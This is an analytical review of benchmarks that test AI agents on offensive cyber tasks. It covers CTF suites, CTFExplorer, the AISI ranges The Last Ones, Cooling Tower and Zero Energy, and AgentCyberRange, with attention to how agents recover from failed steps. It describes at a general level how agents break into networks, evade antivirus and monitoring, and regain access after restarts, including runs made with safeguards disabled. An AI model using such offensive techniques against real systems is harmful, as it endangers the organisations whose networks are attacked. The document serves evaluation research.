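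The index can rank models differently from the flag count. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average index than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it solved 24 of 50 tasks and Flash solved 32. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that Pro reasoned in a more structured and human-like way. But the judge compared each run with an expert's write-up, so it may have given Flash lower scores for solving tasks by other means. Comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts could settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

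The judge also labelled the causes of failure, most often as a gap in knowledge or expertise. This is nearly the opposite of what DeepRed concluded from reading transcripts. Both could be right, since the studies used different models and tasks. But a judge that has the expert's solution may also attribute every failure to missing knowledge, because the write-up contains the step the agent missed.

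An easier safeguard is to use judges from different developers. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tests six models on 240 CTF challenges and uses Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges to reduce the bias of either, though Opus 4.8 is also one of the six models tested. A second judge can expose a preference that only one of them has, but if both misread a transcript in the same way, only a comparison with human judgments can reveal the error.

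### Forty targets at once

Most CTF tasks give an agent one target, so it can change its method but can't switch targets. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026; earlier named CyberExplorer) puts 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and leaves agents to find them and decide how to attack them. It gives partial credit at five levels for each target: identifying the service, listing its details, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and demonstrating the impact. Agents label their findings with these levels as they submit them. A separate grader then compares the findings with a reference solution and marks each stage as covered, partly covered or not covered.

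Much of the recovery in this test comes from the scaffold. It works through the targets using a chain of short-lived agents, each of which passes its findings and failed attempts to the next. Agents must review their progress after using 50% and 80% of their budget. If three agents in a row fail to find the flag, a separate model called the critic can redirect the next one. The scaffold marks a target as a dead end if a set number of attempts find no vulnerability of at least medium severity.

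In one example, the first of a series of GPT-5.2 agents found a suspicious input field on a website, and its successors worked out how to get past the site's filter. This is between recovery and a fresh attempt. Each new agent keeps the record of what failed but starts without its predecessor's full history, which may free it from a bad line of reasoning. The result is evidence of how well the whole system works, but much weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would have recovered alone.

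| Model | Correct flags (of 40) | Wrong flags | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 | 315 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 230 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 | 114 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 346 |

All six models missed most of the flags. Running longer did not help much on its own. Qwen 3.5 used more than eight times as many rounds (passes through the agent loop) as Claude Opus 4.5 but found fewer flags. On two additional challenges, where agents had to break into a public service to reach a hidden one behind it, the best models found two of five flags.

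Rani and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of when to abandon an unproductive path, but two features of its design limit it. Every target has a flag, so whenever the scaffold declares a dead end, it is giving up on a solvable target. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether an agent recognises a target with no weakness, which is a large part of the problem in real attacks. Each target also has its own fixed budget. An agent that leaves one early saves money but apparently gains no extra time for the others, so it benefits little from choosing well when to leave.

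The reported efficiency measures also need care. Rani and colleagues define exploration efficiency as solved targets divided by explored targets, and report 64.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. By their own counts, it solved 11 of 40, or 27.5%. Their redundancy rate, the share of observations that repeat earlier ones, is below 5% for every model. This rate probably covers only what agents submit as findings, in which case an agent could repeat a failing command a hundred times without affecting the rate.

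### Attack trees and routes nobody planned

A milestone list describes the route its writer had in mind. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a write-up can skip steps, merge several into one, or describe only one of the possible solutions. They saw no alternative routes in the transcripts they marked by hand, but their challenges were simple, with a single known path, and their agents rarely got far. Stronger agents on larger networks are more likely to find a route the list leaves out.

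This is a particular problem for measuring recovery, because trying another route is one of the main ways to recover. If an agent fails at the fourth milestone, switches to a different weakness and makes good progress, its score stays at three until it rejoins the planned route. An agent still repeating the failed step gets the same score. If the new route leads directly to administrator rights, the evaluator must decide whether the skipped milestones count. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list for each route, but this works only for routes the evaluator knows about.

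An attack tree is a more general version of the same idea. It starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it, with the conditions each step requires. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees drawn from real incidents to build new simulated networks, some of which include defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Its task-level tests cover a single skill, its path-level tests cover one branch of a tree, and its campaign-level tests simulate a full attack with several possible routes. An agent that leaves one branch for another can still earn credit if the second branch is on the tree.

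Irregular is unusual in naming "recovery from state inconsistencies" as something it measures. A state inconsistency is a mismatch between what the agent assumes about the target and what is true, such as when the agent acts as if it still had access to a machine it has lost. The benchmark also records wrong choices between branches, plans that lead to dead ends, poor troubleshooting and moves that the state of the network makes impossible. Together these would cover most of what an evaluator needs to know about failed steps.

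Outsiders can't easily judge how well the benchmark measures any of this. Irregular describes its measurement of how errors accumulate over long runs as "coarse-grained" and says it may miss gradual deterioration. The company sensibly keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means nobody else can check the trees for missing routes. The description of the benchmark includes no model scores.

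### Rating how hard each step is

Counting milestones also treats them all as equal, although one may take a single lookup and another days of expert work. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to rate the difficulty of each step. The people who write a scenario rate how hard it would be for humans before any model attempts it, so SOLVE+ measures the difficulty of the test, not the agent's performance. Each step is rated on up to five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, social engineering and operational security, which means avoiding detection. A sixth capability, planning and orchestration, gets one rating for the whole scenario. The scale normally runs from 0 to 10. A rating below 4 is within a newcomer's reach, and 7 or more requires an expert.

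Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so Irregular combines the ratings through exponentials. A step with capability ratings c₁ to c₅ has the score

s = ln(e^c₁ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

The 4 ensures that a step with zeros for everything scores zero. The highest rating dominates. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and one with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. A scenario with n steps then has the score

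S = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where P is the rating for planning.

Irregular applies this to a ten-step scenario modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian foreign intelligence, and gets a total of 5.4. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scores 3.4, and one of the easier steps, collecting data there, scores 0.8. In the formula, the harder step carries about 13 times the weight of the easier one (e^3.4 against e^0.8), whereas a milestone count would give each step one point.

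Ratings like these could also improve a recovery rate, because recovering from a failure at a step rated 3.4 is presumably a greater achievement than recovering at one rated 0.8. But difficulty for humans may not match difficulty for models, and none of the six capabilities is recovery. Reconnaissance does get a higher rating when some leads are misleading, a common cause of failed steps. Still, two steps with equal ratings can differ in whether a failure produces a clear error message or no sign at all, and in whether the agent can undo the damage. An evaluator comparing recovery across steps would have to rate both separately.

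## Cyber ranges with a planned attack route

On a cyber range with a planned route, evaluators plant a chain of weaknesses that leads from one machine to the next and score an agent by how far along the chain it gets. AISI has tested many leading models on two such ranges. A group at Fudan University in China has published eight more and describes what went wrong in more detail.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

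The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside. The planned route has 32 milestones, which AISI calls steps. AISI's chart groups them into nine larger stages, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

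AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range, an average of 38 minutes per step. A single step can therefore involve dozens of actions by an agent, including failures and recoveries that the step count leaves out.

The steps in The Last Ones are checkpoints on a largely sequential path, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An agent that gets stuck at step 11 will probably never reach most of the later steps, so a single failure to recover can make it miss 21 steps. On a CTF benchmark, an agent stuck on one task can still try the next.

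Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower includes office IT as well as industrial equipment.

Neither AISI range has active defenders or defensive software, and agents lose no points for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent that fails a step therefore loses little except tokens, and each run on The Last Ones allows up to 100 million of them. This makes recovery easier than in a real company, where a string of failed logins might end the attack.

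### What ten runs can show

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps and no finished runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

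Published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's first result as 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. The May figure is preferable because it is more recent and comes directly from AISI. AISI does not explain the change. It may have tested a different version of the model, since The Decoder's description of the May chart labels one line "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but AISI refers to the model only as GPT-5.5 in its text.

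A difference of one run hardly matters with samples this small. Suppose an agent finishes a fraction f of n runs. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true success rate, is

(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. It works better for small samples than the simpler textbook formula, which would put the lower limit for a model with one success in ten below zero. The table applies it to AISI's results, including one for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July.

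| Model | Runs of The Last Ones finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5, first figure | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, May figure | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

All five intervals overlap. Mythos Preview's increase from 3 to 6 finished runs could easily be chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished a range that the earlier one had failed to finish, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

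More runs would help and would not be very expensive. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500. If a model finished 30 of them, the interval would narrow to 22–40%. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder, but even that would be modest for a government evaluation.

Average steps add information because they include runs that fall short, but they can also hide differences between models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI and found that it reached step 17 on average, almost the same as Opus 4.6's 16. Yet Kimi K3 finished one of its ten runs, while Opus 4.6 finished none. The finished run had 32 steps, so Kimi K3's other nine must have averaged about 15.

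In the same report, the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so the range is becoming less able to distinguish the best models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI has since built harder ranges, such as Zero Energy, which has no planned route.

### Where runs stall

A step count shows where a model stalled, which can correct a wrong conclusion about its skills. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the office IT part of the range. Its failure therefore did not show how well it could attack industrial systems.

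The cause of a stall is harder to find. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. It might have lacked the skill for the next step, or it might have had the skill but lost track of its plan, forgotten a password or kept attacking the wrong machine. AISI says its progress curves cannot distinguish a lack of cyber skill from an inability to sustain a long plan.

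The curves are also harder to interpret because they are averages, usually over ten runs. An average that levels off at step 11 could mean that all ten runs stopped there, or that five stopped at step 6 and five at step 16. One obstacle is probably responsible if all ten stopped at the same step, but if they stopped at different steps, the agent more likely has a general problem with errors. AISI's charts shade the area between the best and worst runs, which gives some idea of the spread but doesn't show where the other eight runs stopped.

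Even a curve for a single run wouldn't show for certain whether the agent recovered from a failed step. An agent that makes no progress for 20 million tokens and then reaches two new steps has probably recovered from a failure, but it may have been doing one long, difficult piece of work that went well throughout. If the agent makes no further progress, the curve looks the same whether it tried many different ideas or kept repeating one.

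In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and finished three of them, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in the rest. A few hard steps late in the chain would explain the difference, as would runs that used up their tokens while still making progress. Seven runs are too few to rule out luck.

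Finished runs also help to interpret unfinished ones. The newer checkpoint completed all 32 steps in six runs, so in the other four it stopped at a step it could pass. It is more likely that the agent took a wrong turn and did not recover, lost information it needed, or ran out of tokens than that it simply lacked the skill. Running out of tokens is plausible because AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached the limit. Luck may also have helped the successful runs. This reasoning does not work for Opus 4.6, because no finished run shows that it could pass the later steps.

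Steps on different ranges are not equivalent, so a recovery rate calculated per step would mean something different on each range. The newer checkpoint finished 60% of its runs on The Last Ones, which corresponds to passing each of 32 equally hard steps 98% of the time. It finished 30% of its runs on Cooling Tower, which corresponds to passing each of seven equally hard steps 84% of the time. Cooling Tower's steps may be larger, with more chances to fail in each one.

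### AgentCyberRange

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight company-like networks with 156 machines in total for *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. Only 43 machines are on a planned attack chain. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, and an agent has to work out which machines matter. Each network has 15 to 23 machines in three to seven subnets, and only a few machines connect one subnet to another.

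Agents start outside the network, knowing only the addresses of a few exposed services. They must break in and then try to take over as many machines as possible. Each run is limited to 500 actions and two hours.

The benchmark scores progress with markers, which are small files the agent writes to a set location on each machine it takes over. A separate program checks each machine for the file. If the task requires administrator rights, the file must go in a folder that only an administrator can write to. Unlike with a milestone list, the agent gets credit even if it broke in by an unexpected route.

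However, markers are much coarser than AISI's steps. An agent that finds a password, builds a connection into the next subnet and then fails to log in scores no more than an agent that does none of this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may undercount partial progress.

They tested six models, each in a commercial coding scaffold, with three runs per range.

| Model | No hints, average | Network map, average | Map and weaknesses, average | No hints, best of three | Map and weaknesses, best of three |
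|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 43.9% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 19.5% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 22.0% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs that the model refused to continue.

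These percentages are apparently shares of 41 targets, since the single-run scores are all multiples of 1/41. That total is close to the number of machines on the attack chains, not the full 156 machines. If so, GPT-5.5 took about 13 targets in an average run without hints and 19 with the fullest hints.

The two-hour limit probably held back the slower models. Without hints, GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per run and Kimi 2.6 averaged 104, so many of their runs must have ended at or near the limit, while GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes. A model on slow servers has less time to recover from a failed step, and the score does not separate server speed from reasoning ability.

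GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% here is hard to compare with its 3 completed runs out of 10 on The Last Ones, and the two results do not amount to the same level of skill. Liu and colleagues report the share of targets taken from a starting point outside the network, while AISI reports the share of runs that finished a whole chain from a starting point inside it. The budgets and scaffolds also differ.

### What the hints reveal

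Liu and colleagues gave agents three levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent got only the entry points. At the middle level, it also got a map of the subnets and the machines that connect them. At the highest level, it also got details of specific weaknesses, such as known vulnerabilities or places where someone had left a password.

The map made almost no difference. GPT-5.5's average rose by less than one percentage point, and three of the six models did slightly worse. Across all six, the average best-of-three score did not change with the map, but adding the weaknesses raised it by 13.4 points.

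The benchmark also has a separate set of tests on 15 web applications with 110 known vulnerabilities. Telling GPT-5.5 which pages were vulnerable raised its average score from 16.1% to 32.1%. Telling it the type of vulnerability as well added less than one point. In both sets of tests, agents gained most from learning where to attack. The first web hint gave the location of the weaknesses, whereas the network map showed only where the machines were.

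This fits the results without hints, where GPT-5.5 found 35% of web vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Agents tended to stay on the obvious pages, so they could recover from every error they met and still miss a vulnerability on a page they never reached.

But wrong guesses about where to attack explain only some of the failures. Even with the fullest hints, which identified the weaknesses, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets in an average run. The remaining failures must come from difficulty carrying out a known attack or moving from one machine to the next, or from running out of time. Liu and colleagues do not say how many came from each.

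### Wasted effort and uncollected clues

Liu and colleagues found that agents in failed runs on the ranges spent many actions on machines with no exploitable weakness. They did this even though their prompt included instructions to identify the exposed service worth attacking and not to spread their effort evenly over hardened or decoy entry points.

A machine with no weakness makes recovery awkward because nothing obviously goes wrong. The agent's commands run properly but find nothing, either because the machine is secure or because the agent has not yet tried the right thing. An agent can safely assume the latter in a CTF task, but nearly three in four machines on these ranges have no weakness. Agents should often give up on a machine, and this benchmark can measure whether they do, unlike CTFExplorer, where every target had a flag.

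Liu and colleagues describe the effort agents wasted on decoys, but they don't give the share of actions that went to decoys or how long agents stayed on each one. They record every action, so they could probably calculate both. Comparing how many actions an agent takes on a decoy before moving on with how long it takes to break into a real target would show whether it gives up at sensible times.

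Agents also failed after completing a step successfully. On one range, the planned route starts with a company wiki. The agent must break into the wiki, search it for passwords, use them to open a source code repository, and find a new vulnerability in one of the programs there. The agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. No model completed the route without hints. A specialised penetration-testing agent designed by Deng and colleagues also failed, given the same prompt, tools and budget.

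In this case the agent sees no failed step at the time, because it has taken over the machine and earned the credit. The problem appears only later, when the agent can find no way to move further. To recover, it must reconsider a machine it had treated as finished. The desktop agents that Hu and colleagues tested had similar trouble with mistakes that became visible only many steps later.

The prompt may have caused part of the failure. It told agents to keep moving and that taking over more machines usually scored better than gaining full control of one, so an agent that left the wiki quickly was arguably following its instructions. Running the same range with a prompt that told agents to search each machine before leaving would show how much of the failure was due to the models.

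Agents sometimes search a machine they have taken over and use what they find. On another range, GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting tool, searched a database there and found an administrator's login for a second machine, from which it reached a third. It then failed to find the credentials it needed for a message server and did not complete the chain.

### Different results from the same starting point

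GPT-5.5's results varied a lot across its three runs. Without hints, it took about 18 of the 41 targets at least once but averaged only 13 per run, so an average run missed more than a quarter of the targets the model could take. With the fullest hints, it took 28 at least once and averaged 19, so an average run missed about a third. The hints let the model take many more targets but didn't make it more consistent. DeepSeek V4 Pro was even less consistent, taking 14 targets at least once with the fullest hints but averaging fewer than seven.

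These gaps exaggerate the number of separate failures. If an agent fails to take over a machine early in a chain, it also misses every target behind it, so one bad decision can account for several missing markers. The web tests have less of this problem because many of the vulnerabilities are independent of each other. GPT-5.5's results varied there too. It found 31 vulnerabilities in at least one of three runs, but only 17 of them in two or more.

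Two GPT-5.5 runs against the same vulnerable message server show what can cause such a difference. In one run, the agent used a standard exploitation tool and failed, while in the other it wrote its own attack program and eventually took over the machine.

The first run therefore probably did not fail for lack of skill. After the standard tool failed, the agent did not successfully switch to an approach within its abilities. This finding is much more informative than a missing marker, and it answers, for one server, the question that AISI could not answer about stalls on The Last Ones.

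The successful run is weaker evidence of recovery. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the agent tried the standard tool first and switched when it failed, or wrote its own program from the start. Only switching after a failure would be a recovery. The word "eventually" suggests that some attempts failed, but it does not show what the agent changed between them.

### Restarts and defences

Some machines in AgentCyberRange restart periodically during a run, which cuts off an agent that has not prepared a way back in. The evaluators cause this change in the environment themselves, so they can know exactly when the failure happens.

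That makes restarts a promising way to measure recovery directly. An evaluator could record whether the agent notices that it has lost access, how many actions it takes to get back in, and whether it then makes further progress. Liu and colleagues report none of these figures, and they list maintaining access as a technique for only one of the eight ranges. The markers don't measure recovery either, because a machine counts as taken once the checking program has detected the file. An agent that later loses the machine keeps the credit, and the loss hurts it only if it needs that machine to go further.

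Four of the ranges require agents to evade defences, including antivirus software that blocks or removes suspicious files. On one range, a monitoring program also watches running processes and outgoing connections, and can shut down malicious activity. In some ranges, a simulated defender reacts to signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins or noisy scanning.

Agents coped well with at least one of these defences. When antivirus software deleted a file that gave them remote access, they could alter the file and quickly get back in. This counts as recovery, but it is about the easiest kind, because the loss is obvious, its cause is fairly clear and the repair doesn't require a new plan. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it worked.

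The same agents repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the logs. A penetration tester trying to stay hidden would consider these serious mistakes. The agents had less reason to avoid them, because alarms did not lower their score and the prompt told them to proceed aggressively. Being detected gives an agent a failure to recover from only if a defender responds in a way the agent can see.

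Liu and colleagues do not report how much the defences slowed agents. Comparing the four defended ranges with the other four would not isolate this effect, because the two groups of ranges also differ in layout, software and number of decoys. Running the same range with its defences on and off would show how many more steps fail under defence, and how many of those failures agents overcome.

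## Cyber ranges with defences or no planned route

Evaluators who plant a chain of weaknesses in a range know that a route through it exists. A real network may have no such route, and an intruder's mistakes may alert somebody. In 2026, AISI built a range called Zero Energy that has no planted route and some automated defences. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. They almost certainly recovered from many failed steps, but it is much less clear how efficiently they did so, or how they would have fared against a defender who responded.

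### Searching without a guaranteed route

An agent that gets lost on a range with a planned route can recheck the machines it has already compromised, because the designer left a way forward somewhere. Without a planned route, the agent has to form its own hypotheses about where a weakness might be, test them and discard the ones that fail.

This changes how long an agent should persist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a service has a weakness, and that each sensible attempt finds an existing weakness 20% of the time. After k failed attempts, the chance that there is a weakness at all is

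0.5 × 0.8ᵏ / (0.5 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.5)

This falls to 25% after five failures and 10% after ten. The chance that the next attempt works also falls, from 10% at the start to 5% and then 2%. In a CTF task with one service, the agent can assume that the weakness exists, so on the same figures its eleventh attempt would still have a 20% chance of working. Persistence that makes sense in a CTF task can therefore waste effort on a network with no planned route.

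Without a planned route, the evaluator also has no list of milestones. AISI can count 32 steps on The Last Ones because it designed them. On a network with no planned route, an evaluator can still check which machines an agent controls, but not how much of the attack remains. An agent that has spent a day ruling out false leads may be close to succeeding but show no measurable progress.

### Zero Energy

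AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate parts for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and administrators. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which blocks suspicious activity on individual machines.

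The agent started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the agent only this objective and no internet access.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), neither Astra model failed in any run it completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never reached the goal. The table adds run counts from Constantin, medians from Zorz, and Wilson intervals calculated with the previous section's formula.

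| Model | Completed runs | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 76–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 74–100% |

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only widen the interval to 65–99%.

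The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is too large to be luck, unlike most differences between models on The Last Ones. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only two attempts, its interval would not overlap those in the table. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

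But all of these runs were on one network with one goal, so they show that the Astra models are reliable on Zero Energy and provide much less evidence about other networks. Results on a single test also tend to jump from no successes to no failures when a model's ability passes the level the test requires.

A broader test suggests a less abrupt change than the Zero Energy results do. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest tier, called elite. The difficulty labels are not very reliable, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

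### What the running times suggest

When every run succeeds, completion times are more informative than the score. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took nearly three times as long. Every run had the same model, network and objective, so most of the difference probably came from which hypotheses the agent tried first, how long it took to drop the bad ones, and which route it found.

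The slow runs would therefore be useful for studying recovery. The fastest run gives a rough idea of how long a fairly direct attack takes, although it may contain failed steps too. An evaluator could measure how much of each slower run's extra time the agent spent on leads it later abandoned. The extra time would be strong evidence about recovery if the slow runs followed the same route as the fastest one after many hours on false leads, but weak evidence if they mostly followed longer routes.

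The comparison between the two Astra models is harder to interpret. Both cost roughly $10 per hour, and GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. It may have made fewer mistakes or recovered from them faster, but it may also have run on faster servers. Zorz gives a median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. The same figure for GPT-6 Astra would help to show whether the older model did more work or just ran more slowly.

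### Hypotheses, experiments and repaired tools

AISI's technical report describes behaviour that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. Zorz quotes AISI's account of agents that "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and combined what they learned on different systems. The agents also built or repaired their own tools and drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography.

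Repairing a tool is recovery from a faulty action. This is probably the easier kind of recovery, because a broken program often produces an error message and agents get plenty of practice fixing code.

Experiments can help an agent find wrong hypotheses, which are harder to detect. Suppose an attack on a service has failed several times without an error message. The agent can try the same attack on a test system that it knows is vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, the agent's tool is probably at fault. If it works, the agent's belief about the service is more likely to be wrong. The experiment gives the agent feedback that the target does not, so an agent that runs good experiments should spend less time repeating failed attacks.

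AISI's description is good evidence that the agents recovered from failed steps. A tool that needs repair has already failed, and an agent is unlikely to find an unknown route through a hardened network without following some false leads. But calculating a recovery rate would require transcripts with the failed steps marked, not just a description of the agents' behaviour.

The perfect score does not show the recovery rate either. If the route contains ten equally difficult obstacles, an agent must get past each one at least 97% of the time to reach a success rate of 76%, the lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra. In the first section's formula, p + (1 − p)r, the lowest recovery rate (r) that fits this figure depends on how often the agent gets past an obstacle on the first try (p).

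| Right at the first try (p) | Lowest recovery rate that fits (r) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 98% | 0% |

The 50% row is more plausible than the 98% row for a network with no known route, so the agents probably recovered from most of the failures that blocked them. But the count of ten obstacles is an assumption, and the true number could be quite different because nobody planned the route.

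In a successful run, the agent has by definition got past every failure that mattered, so its recovery rate would be close to 100% even if it spent six hours repeating a useless attack. Evaluators studying successful runs would do better to measure how many actions or tokens pass between a failed step and the next real progress, or to count only recoveries that happen within a set limit.

It is also unclear how much of the new behaviour comes from the models and how much from the range. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI says the models may be better at solving problems on their own than earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure makes that likely. But AISI's earlier ranges had planted weaknesses that agents could exploit with existing methods, so agents had less reason to do original research there. GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts from Zero Energy would help settle this. If it kept trying standard attacks,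 the change is in the models. If it also formed hypotheses and ran experiments but chose them badly, the range brought out the behaviour and the newer models were just better at it.

### How the test conditions affected the result

A fault in the range's router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz reports that they could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", the usual term for a test that begins with the attacker already inside. The agents still had no login credentials.

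The fault removed part of the attack, so the agents never faced the failures they might have had there. The results are therefore weak evidence about getting into the network from outside, but still good evidence about what the agents could do once inside. The Last Ones also starts inside the network.

It would be useful to know whether the agents found the fault after trying the outer machines and failing, which would be an impressive recovery, or reached the internal systems straight away and had nothing to recover from. According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Researchers will then be able to see whether agents struggle more with getting in or with what comes afterwards.

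AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the range, where virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder for an intruder who controls a machine to steal the login secrets in its memory. Intruders often use stolen credentials to move from one machine to the next, so the agents may have had an easier time than they would on a company network with Credential Guard. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

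The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, which could have made the task easier or harder. Agents had fewer places to look and fewer false leads, so they probably met fewer dead ends than they would in a large company's network. But old systems and careless users give an attacker more ways in, and more alternatives when one attack fails. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

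The goal was also narrow. The agents had to obtain a single secret, so they knew when they had finished, much as with a flag. A thief after the company's research would also have to work out which files were valuable and get them out. On the other hand, the agents had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation when a tool failed or check for published weaknesses in a product. Deng and colleagues found that documentation for missing tools noticeably improved results on web tasks, so internet access might have made some recoveries quicker.

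AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do and says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is a fair claim about the models' skill, but the results do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because most companies with a network this well protected would also have someone monitoring it.

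Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. Automated blocking makes a failure obvious, as the antivirus software on AgentCyberRange did. A human defender might instead leave the intruder alone for a while to learn what it is after, then cut off all its access at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

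### RAND's case for active defenders

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that evaluators now need tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. The study compares agents working largely alone with people using chatbots.

In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical users attempted a set of CTF challenges with help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. Even with eight hours, they almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage. RAND's researchers then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

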